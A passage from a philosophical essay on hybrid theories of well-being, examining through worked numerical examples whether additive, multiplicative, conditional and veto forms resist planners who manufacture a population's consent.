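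Choosing between the many such formulas is hard. Sarch (2012), in *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, argues that the mathematically simplest multi-component theory fails, and favours a more elaborate one.

### Hurka's criticism

Hurka thinks hybrid theorists misdescribe their own theories. They say their theories combine something subjective, such as pleasure, with something objective, such as knowledge. But if any pleasure could be the subjective ingredient, enjoying chocolate would do as well as loving poetry. The pleasure has to be fitting, which means it is taken in something that deserves it. Pleasure in reading poetry fits its object whether or not the reader has any further attitude to that pleasure. Hurka concludes that fittingness is an objective property, and that hybrid theories really combine one objective good with another.

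Hurka supports this with unpleasant attitudes that also fit their objects. People may be ashamed of their own malice, and the shame fits the malice just as well as pleasure fits poetry. If combining malice with shame adds extra value, then the fit matters and pleasure has no special role. If it doesn't, hybrid theorists have to explain why a good fit adds value only when it feels pleasant, and Hurka doesn't see how they could.

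Hurka also argues that each ingredient, correctly described, has considerable value by itself. Suppose Picasso had painted only for money, with no interest in painting for its own sake, but had plenty of other pleasures. Hurka thinks his life would still have been considerably better than if he had earned the same money counting blades of grass. Attitudes can also be valuable without their objects. If Aristotle was pleased with what he took to be his knowledge of the laws of motion, his pleasure was a fitting attitude to knowledge, even though his physics was largely false. Hurka regards fitting attitudes as a form of virtue, and so as good.

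This weakens the case for multiplying. Suppose that knowledge is worth 5 and a fitting pleasure in it is worth 3. Someone who has both gets 8, and someone who has the knowledge but doesn't care about it gets 5. The difference is the value of the missing pleasure. Parfit would be right that something important is missing, but addition would explain this without assuming that knowledge is worth less when nobody enjoys it.

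Hurka acknowledges that adding up the values of different goods has its own difficulty, since enough mindless pleasure could make up for a complete lack of knowledge and achievement. One remedy he considers is to have each good add less value the more of it a person has already had.

Hurka doesn't claim to have refuted hybrid theories. He allows that the combination might have some extra value, but doubts that anyone could tell it apart from the values of the parts. He argues by analogy that if you are pleased about another person's happiness, the total value seems to be just the value of that happiness plus the value of your pleasure. A hybrid theorist could answer that a person's own good works differently, and for some goods this seems right. Someone who takes no pleasure in a friend's company hardly has a friendship at all, rather than a slightly less valuable one. So friendship may be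 closer to the multiplicative form and knowledge to the additive one, and a single formula for a whole society would have to average over such differences.

### When either one is enough

Another response to Hurka is to agree that enjoying the good is a purely objective idea and to look elsewhere for a hybrid theory. Wall and Sobel propose that a theory has a subjective element only if warrantless attitudes play a role in it. Theories like Kagan's fail this test because they count only attitudes that their objects deserve.

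Wall and Sobel think a good theory should pass this test because of matters of taste, such as preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla. On their robust hybrid theory, such preferences can therefore create benefits, at least when people know what the thing they favour is like and it isn't objectively bad. Objective goods can also benefit people who don't care about them. A child whose parents make her play the violin may benefit from developing her talent even if she never comes to like playing.

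This is roughly the additive form, with the restriction that endorsing something bad may add nothing. But Wall and Sobel add that a life isn't good overall unless it is acceptable by both standards. Enough misery can ruin a life full of achievement, and a debased or pointless life isn't good however much the person living it likes it. This requirement resembles the conditional form, except that it sets a threshold for O as well as for endorsement, and applies both to the life as a whole rather than to each good in it. They also think that one good can have both kinds of value. *Hybrid Goods* (Wall and Sobel 2025) gives friendship and Rawls's counter of grass as examples.

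Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, denies even more explicitly that either element is necessary. On this theory, a thing is good for a person if they care about it sufficiently and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of anyone's attitude, or both. Independent goods include love, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Desires count only if they are stable and part of the person's idea of who they are, so a labourer's lifelong devotion to a lord could count, but a week's enthusiasm would not.

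The theory implies that the same thing can be both good and bad for someone. Van Weelden imagines Jill, who is in a loving relationship with Jacqueline but was brought up to think such relationships sinful and is averse to being in one. The relationship is good for Jill because loving bonds are good for people, and bad for her because of her aversion. Conversely, obedience could be good for a labourer who cares deeply about it, but bad because it leaves the labourer without autonomy. Kagan finds it unacceptable that a single feature of a thing could be both good and bad for the same person. Van Weelden replies that we can still ask whether the good outweighs the bad.

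Van Weelden doubts that any general rule governs this weighing, and would settle it case by case. If that is right, w could not be a single number. The theory weighs both considerations where they conflict, instead of ignoring the smaller one, so O + wE is closer to it than "the larger of O and wE" is.

### Endorsement in both roles at once

A view can also be hybrid by treating endorsement both as part of a future's value and as evidence about O. Velleman gives people's judgements of their own lives both roles. Van Weelden divides the roles between different people. On Van Weelden's view, what a person cares about helps to make things good for that person, and the beliefs of those who love the person most are evidence of what those good things are. Those beliefs would be weak evidence in the planners' society, because the planners trained the parents as well as the children.

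Suppose O is equally likely to be 8 or 2, so its expected value is 5. Suppose also that the additive form is correct and that universal endorsement adds 4. For simplicity, suppose the whole population counts as one witness, so either everybody endorses their world or nobody does.

If nobody has shaped the population, learning that everyone endorses their world raises the probability that O is 8 from 0.5 to 0.75, on the likelihoods used earlier. The expected value of O is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5, and adding 4 for the endorsement itself gives 10.5. If planners have shaped the population, the probability that O is 8 rises only to 0.505. The expected value of O is then about 5.03, and the total is about 9.03.

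| Population | Expected O, ignoring endorsement | Change due to evidence | Endorsement itself | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 5 | +1.5 | +4 | 10.5 |
| Shaped | 5 | +0.03 | +4 | 9.03 |

Debunking the endorsement removes nearly all of the 1.5 it contributed as evidence but does not change the 4. Only a genuineness condition, or some other theory about which endorsement counts, could remove the 4.

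Most of the increase from 5 to 9.03 comes from endorsement that the observer expected before any survey. An observer who knows about the training gives a probability of 0.98 that the population will endorse its world, so the expected total before a survey is 5 + 0.98 × 4 = 8.92. Learning that everyone approves raises it by only 0.11. In the unshaped population, the same result raises the expected total by 3.1, from 7.4 to 10.5. Endorsement can therefore make up a large part of a future's value even when asking people about it would tell the observer very little.

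Debunking lowers the expected total more if endorsement has to be fitting to count, because doubts about O are then also doubts about whether the endorsement adds anything. Suppose the 4 is added only if O is 8, because a society with an O of 2 doesn't deserve the approval. The endorsement's expected value is then 3 in the unshaped population and about 2.02 in the shaped one, and the totals are 9.5 and 7.05.

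An observer who gives endorsement both roles can easily count it twice. Suppose the observer calls a society good if its total value is at least 6. Universal endorsement adds 4, so a society that everyone endorses is certain to be good, even if its O is only 2. The observer would be wrong to infer from "good" that O is 8 and then add 4 for the endorsement to reach 12, because this counts the 4 once as evidence about O and again as a component of the total. The correct figure for the shaped population was 9.03.

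To avoid this, the observer should define the likelihoods in terms of O alone, estimate O first, and add the component once at the end. A government could make the same mistake with an index of well-being. It might give a district points for life satisfaction, and also use life satisfaction to estimate people's health where there are no clinics to provide data. Both uses are legitimate, but an official who then cites the district's high overall score as further evidence that its people are healthy counts the same survey answers twice.

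## Whether hybrid views resist manufactured consent

A hybrid view seems to handle the case of the planners well, since training the labourers to love the ranks doesn't make the ranks any better. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, makes a similar argument about individuals, imagining a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that happens. Nothing frustrates them, but they also lose any motive to change things and sink into lethargy. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, it leaves people in the real world and changes their desires to fit it. A simple desire theory implies that people should use the machine, which Forrester thinks is clearly wrong.

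Desire theorists might try to avoid this result by judging a change of desires by the person's earlier desires. Forrester objects that this would count against almost any change, including a child's giving up the wish to be an astronaut. Judging the change by the person's later desires would again favor the machine, because the easiest desires to satisfy are those the world already satisfies. Requiring desires to be coherent doesn't help much either, since a person with no desires meets that requirement perfectly. Forrester instead proposes that a satisfied desire adds more to well-being the more fitting it is, meaning the more desirable its object. The machine would make people want all the injustice in the world, but satisfying those desires would do them little or no good.

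Shapers could be more selective than this machine. Suppose someone has ten ambitious desires, each with a fittingness of 0.8, and satisfies half of them. The weighted sum is 5 × 0.8 = 4. If shapers replace these with ten modest desires, each with a fittingness of 0.5, and the person satisfies them all, the sum rises to 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the person is better off by Forrester's standard. Weighting desires by fittingness therefore protects people from a machine that makes them want everything, but shapers can still raise the sum by making people want things that are fairly good and easy to get.

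### Four futures

The same problem arises for whole populations. In the table, O is again independent value and E is the share of people who endorse their world. All the figures are invented.

| Future | O | E | Source of people's attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good but disputed | 8 | 0.5 | Ordinary upbringing and open argument |
| B: poor | 2 | 1 | Conditioning |
| C: middling | 5 | 1 | Conditioning |
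| D: worthless | 0 | 1 | Conditioning |

Most people who worry about manufactured consent would want a theory to prefer A. The next table shows what each form of hybrid view implies, where w is again the weight of endorsement. It includes the version of the additive form in which endorsement only increases value that is already there.

| Form | A | B | C | D | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
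| Additive, w = 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 4 | A |
| Additive, w = 10 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 10 | C |
| Increasing existing value, O × (1 + 0.5E) | 10 | 3 | 7.5 | 0 | A |
| Multiplicative, O × E | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | C |
| Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | A |
| Conditional, threshold 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | C |
| Disjunctive, larger of O and wE, w = 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Disjunctive, larger of O and wE, w = 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | B, C and D tie |

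On the additive form, the result depends on w. A has 3 more points of independent value than C, but C has twice the endorsement, which is worth an extra half of w. C therefore overtakes A when w is above 6. B overtakes A above 12, and even D, which has no independent value, does so above 16. A weight slightly above 6 isn't extreme. It makes universal endorsement worth a little more than three-quarters of A's independent value, which may seem modest to anyone who thinks that people's own view of their lives matters most. Nobody knows how to measure w, so a defender of the additive form can't be sure that it favours A.

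The multiplicative form assigns no value to D, as its defenders would hope, and ranks A well above B. But it ranks C first, so although conditioning can't make a worthless world valuable, it can raise a mediocre one above a good one whose people disagree about it. The version in which endorsement increases existing value is less vulnerable to this problem. If full endorsement multiplies independent value by 1 + k, C overtakes A only when k is above 3, meaning that full endorsement more than quadruples a world's value. B and D never overtake A, whatever the value of k.

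The disjunctive form has a different problem when w is large. At a weight of 10, B, C and D all score 10, so once everyone approves of a worthless world, raising its independent value from 0 to 9 doesn't improve its score. Woodard advises being suspicious of any claim that all hybrid theories solve some problem, because the theories differ so much. That applies here, since even two versions of the same form can rank different futures as best.

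### What each view rewards

A theory that ranks A first may still give A's rulers a reason to manufacture consent. On the multiplicative form, winning over another tenth of A's population adds 0.8 to its score, while raising its independent value by one point adds only 0.5. Manufactured approval adds more to a world's score the higher that world's independent value is, and it adds nothing in D.

If A's rulers won over everyone, they would raise the score from 4 to 8. To gain as much by improving the world, they would have to double its independent value to 16. They could even raise the score by making the world worse. If they could get unanimous approval only by closing the newspapers and controlling the schools, and this lowered the world's independent value by 3 points, the score would still rise from 4 to 5, and A would have become C.

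The additive form gives the same reward for approval however good or bad the world is otherwise. If the weight on approval, w, is 4, winning over a tenth of the population adds 0.4, less than adding one point of independent value. If w is 10, the two changes are worth the same, and rulers with a limited budget would choose whichever was cheaper.

The conditional form gives the whole reward once support reaches the threshold. Suppose A has a million people and the threshold is 0.6, so its rulers need 600,000 supporters. If they have 500,000, the first 99,999 converts add nothing and the next one adds all 8. Rulers just below the threshold therefore have a strong incentive to use a little propaganda, while those well above it have none.

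A few of A's dissenters may never have noticed what is good about their society, and a teacher who showed them would be doing them a favour. But under the formulas, a new supporter adds the same value whether a teacher or a propagandist persuaded them.

Hybrid views resist force better than they resist manipulation. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, starts from the view that people benefit from a good only if they endorse it. Serena Olsaretti argues that people are unlikely to endorse what someone forces on them, and Intropi extends her argument to cases where people have no alternative. Someone whose family locks the door at Christmas gatherings may come to despise the gatherings, and a government that bans cigarettes may make smoking more attractive. Intropi concludes that people's freedom to do things that are bad for them is usually valuable, because taking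 it away tends to undermine their endorsement of what is good for them. Basic biological needs are probably an exception, since most people would still endorse being alive or well fed even under compulsion.

This argument depends on an empirical link between force and resentment, which shapers can break. Intropi considers the objection that a guest who wrongly believes the door is unlocked won't resent the party. Intropi replies that people usually know which freedoms they have, and that a liberal theory of justice should assume the state doesn't deceive or manipulate them. That assumption is reasonable in a theory of what a just state may do, but it excludes the planners' society. On the multiplicative form, rulers willing to manipulate people have a reason to prefer manipulation to force, because force lowers E and successful manipulation raises it.

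### Adding a genuineness condition

An obvious repair is to give manufactured endorsement less weight. Suppose that, under a genuineness condition, endorsement has a weight of 1 in A but only 0.3 in B, C and D.

| Form | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, w = 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Multiplicative | 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

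A now wins easily on the additive and multiplicative forms. Even a much milder condition would have been enough, since C falls behind A on both forms as soon as manufactured endorsement counts for less than 0.8 times as much as ordinary endorsement. The condition doesn't help where the threshold is 0.6, because A itself fails to reach it and all four futures score 0.

Hybrid theorists may have a reason of their own to adopt such a condition. Woodard says that Kagan and Robert Adams, who both hold that well-being consists in enjoying what is good, recognize that they must explain how the enjoyment and the good have to be connected. One question is whether the good has to cause the enjoyment, and in what way. If it has to, people in C who approve of their world because of their schooling aren't benefiting from its music and hospitals in the way that well-being requires. The figure of 0.3 could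 then represent the part of their approval that the music and hospitals produce.

It is hard to say which causes are the right ones. A good music teacher also causes a pupil's enjoyment, by helping them hear what is good in the music. The connection between the enjoyment and the good thing enjoyed can also be indirect. Adams describes someone who swims the English Channel, finds most of the hours in the water miserable, and savours the achievement later. C's planners might claim that their schools teach labourers to savour a hard life in the same way. To reject this, a hybrid theorist has to show that the labourers' pleasure would have been much the same if there had been nothing to savour.

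A more basic worry is that the resistance to manufactured consent comes entirely from the genuineness condition. Once the condition applies, A has both the most independent value and the most endorsement that counts (0.5 against 0.3), so a theory that considered only one of the two would also rank A first. The hybrid structure affects only how B, C and D compare with one another. Without the condition, the multiplicative form ranks C first.

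A defender could answer that independent value is a safeguard in case the condition fails. Suppose shapers learned to produce endorsement that passed every test of genuineness. A theory that counted only endorsement would then rate D, which everyone endorses, twice as highly as A, while the multiplicative form would still give D a value of zero. This is a real advantage over pure endorsement theories, but only for worthless worlds. C would then again rank above A.

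The condition may also penalise the same thing twice. If autonomy is one of the goods that make up independent value, C's score may already have fallen, say from 7 to 5, because its schools left people less autonomous. Discounting the endorsement as well would then count the same training against C again. A hybrid theorist might defend doing both on the grounds that losing autonomy is bad in itself and also spoils the enjoyment of other goods, but this needs an argument.

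### Telling contented people that their lives are worth little

The condition has a drawback. It cuts C's value from 15 to 8 on the additive form with w at 10, and from 5 to 1.5 on the multiplicative form. A twin of C with the same houses, friendships, songs and unanimous approval, but where nobody set out to shape anyone, would keep its full value of 5 on the multiplicative form. A labourer in C and a counterpart in the twin may feel exactly the same about their work and their children, but on that form the labourer in C gets less than a third as much good from them.

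The labourer could reasonably find this insulting, as disabled people may when outsiders attribute their contentment to adaptation. Under the theory the planners are to blame, but that makes little difference to the labourer, whose life still counts as worth so little.

A common reply is that a ranking of futures is meant for choosing which future to bring about. It implies that the planners chose wrongly, but doesn't settle how anyone should treat the labourers now that they exist. A visitor to C can still respect them and help them get what they want. The reply needs a principle like Velleman's, that a person's dignity doesn't depend on how well their life is going. A doctor who cared only about total well-being would give a single dose of medicine to a citizen of A rather than a labourer, because the theory rates the citizen's remaining years more highly.

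Terlazzo's *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) gives the reply some support by arguing that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. If so, one can consistently object to someone's training beforehand and help them satisfy the resulting preferences afterwards. This works best for people who had other values first, such as a rebel whom the planners retrained at thirty. Labourers born into their role had no earlier perspective of their own, so the earlier judgement has to come from whoever was deciding how to raise them.

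Forrester is suspicious of separating the two questions in the case of the desire machine. Some desire theorists might say that people shouldn't enter the machine even though life inside it is better. Forrester asks what could make entering imprudent if not some effect on a person's well-being. The separation is easier to defend for the planners, because they are choosing for other people and could wrong them without making them worse off. But the reply removes the insult only by turning the genuineness condition into a judgement about what the planners did, and the condition then no longer lowers C's value. If the labourers' lives really are as good as those in the twin society, C should have its original score back, and on the multiplicative form it beats A again.

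The labourers might add that they are glad the planners acted as they did, since otherwise they wouldn't exist. Harman (2015) discusses a similar difficulty about parents in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. Harman thinks that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the experience's value. One objection is that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. Their gladness is reasonable, but a parent could feel it even if having a child at that time had been a mistake. Likewise, the labourers' reasonable gladness that they exist doesn't show that the planners chose well. If the planners had founded A instead, its people would have been just as glad that nobody had founded C.

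Both questions arise again whenever children are born. Most labourers in C presumably want their own children to grow up loving the ranks. Respect for people who already exist is a reason to let them teach this, but the ranking of futures is a reason against it. The planners' successors have to decide for each generation whether to repeat the original training.

### Who estimates independent value

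The comparison of the four futures took the independent values as given. In practice someone has to estimate them, and the planners may have trained that person.

Suppose C's scholars accept the multiplicative form and apply it carefully. They have learned that order and deference are good in themselves, so they put C's independent value at 9 and A's at 4. They also accept the genuineness condition, but they regard their own schooling as sound and A's as neglect, so they count all of the endorsement in C as genuine and only 0.3 of it in A. C then scores 9, and A scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The planners produced this result by training the people who apply the theory, without changing the theory itself.

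An outside observer doesn't have this training but can't see independent value from a distance. The observer can easily find out, however, that everyone in C approves of their society and that half the people in A don't approve of theirs. Suppose the observer talks to two people from each society. On the likelihoods used earlier, one approval and one dissent from an unshaped society lower the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.3, while two approvals from a society that shapers have certainly influenced leave it at about 0.51. The observer correctly gives C's approval almost no weight but still thinks C more likely to be good than A, because discounting manufactured approval doesn't offset the dissent that people in A freely express.

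These figures are unfair to A because they count every dissenter as complaining of a bad life, when many may object to a tax or to their neighbours' religion. An observer would learn more by asking what the complaints were about, and how many came from people who were hungry or afraid, than by only counting them.

Measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as length of life, would help, but they may leave out the things on which A and C differ most. Suppose that health, food and safety contribute 3 points in each society, and that things such as freedom and equal standing, whose value the scholars of C deny, contribute another 5 in A and 2 in C. If the observer leaves these out because they are controversial, both societies score 3.

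Shapers might also be able to change what is good for people. Forrester allows that whether a desire is fitting can depend on whose desire it is. It is fitting for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food. If the planners selected temperaments for long enough, serving a lord might come to suit labourers as dog food suits dogs. C's independent value would then rise along with its endorsement, and discounting the endorsement wouldn't remove the gain in independent value. A hybrid theorist could insist that servitude is bad for any being with human-level intelligence, whatever its temperament. This blocks the manoeuvre, but it relies on a standard that people very different from us may have no reason to share.

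### Endorsement as a veto

Another option is to count people's rejection of their world but not their approval. On this view, approval from a population whose attitudes have been shaped is neither evidence that its world is good nor part of what makes it good. How good a future is depends only on its value apart from endorsement, but a future is unacceptable if too many of the people in it reject it.

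This resembles the conditional form, but it doesn't count people who are indifferent or undecided as opponents. Suppose that half of A's people endorse it, 30 per cent have no settled opinion and 20 per cent reject it. With a threshold of 0.6, the conditional form gives A a score of 0. If a future fails only when more than a quarter of its people reject it, A passes and keeps its score of 8, while C passes with 5. The view doesn't require a weight for endorsement, and shapers gain nothing by increasing enthusiasm. For example, a school course that made labourers fonder of the food they already had wouldn't raise a future's score.

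Shapers would still gain by turning rejection into indifference. If 30 per cent of A's people rejected it, the rulers could avoid the veto by making one in six of those people apathetic. Making people apathetic may be easier than making them love their world. More ambitious shapers could remove the capacity to dissent, by selecting for docile temperaments or by ensuring that nobody ever hears of another way to live. No one in C would then object to anything, so a simple veto would have no effect.

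According to Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, Williams thought that a demand for justification isn't sufficient to show that rulers owe one, because anyone with a grievance can make a demand. It isn't necessary either, because rulers can use coercive power to drill people into accepting that power. On this account, the planners may owe a justification even though no one in C demands one.

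Counting suffering as well as complaint would strengthen the veto. Jennifer Hawkins, whose theory Woodard describes, ranks the lives a person might lead by their informed preferences and by how they feel. Preferences usually take priority, but feelings take priority when people feel so bad that it distorts their judgement. A veto could likewise treat anyone who feels that bad as rejecting their world, whatever they say about it. This would protect miserable labourers who have learned never to complain, but not labourers whom the planners have made incapable of minding.

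It would also help to know whether people could have lived differently. Intropi develops another of Olsaretti's arguments, that an outsider who sees only how people live has more reason to think they endorse it if they had alternatives, including bad ones. Looking at people's alternatives also spares the state from prying into their attitudes. But we learn little from the fact that people had alternatives when the training works on nearly everyone.

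The veto resists the planners only if it includes a capacity requirement, so that silence counts as acceptance only where people are able to dissent. A society whose shapers had destroyed that ability would then fail, so B, C and D would fail and A would pass. But this brings back the genuineness condition and applies it to silence instead of approval, so someone has to judge whether the capacity is intact. Complaints about the soup are evidence that people can dissent, but planners who expected this test would leave such minor complaints alone. The requirement also needs an exception for infants and animals, who can't reject a society but haven't lost the ability through anyone's interference. Planners who select temperaments would try to use that exception, since no individual labourer has lost anything either.

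The planners could also manufacture dissent by teaching labourers to loathe every society without ranks. If the veto applied to proposed changes, the labourers would use it to block any move from C towards A, which would protect the planners' system. The remedy is to give much more weight to people's rejection of the world they live in, which the planners tried to prevent, than to their rejection of the alternatives, which the planners encouraged.

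The capacity requirement is easier to apply before the shaping begins, because planners know if they are proposing to breed docility into their descendants. Centuries later, someone would have to infer this from the absence of complaints. The requirement would forbid the plan however grateful the descendants would be. But if the planners go ahead anyway and C comes to exist, its people will still need food, medicine and decisions about their children's schools, and a rule about what founders may do doesn't help anyone judge how well those people are living.
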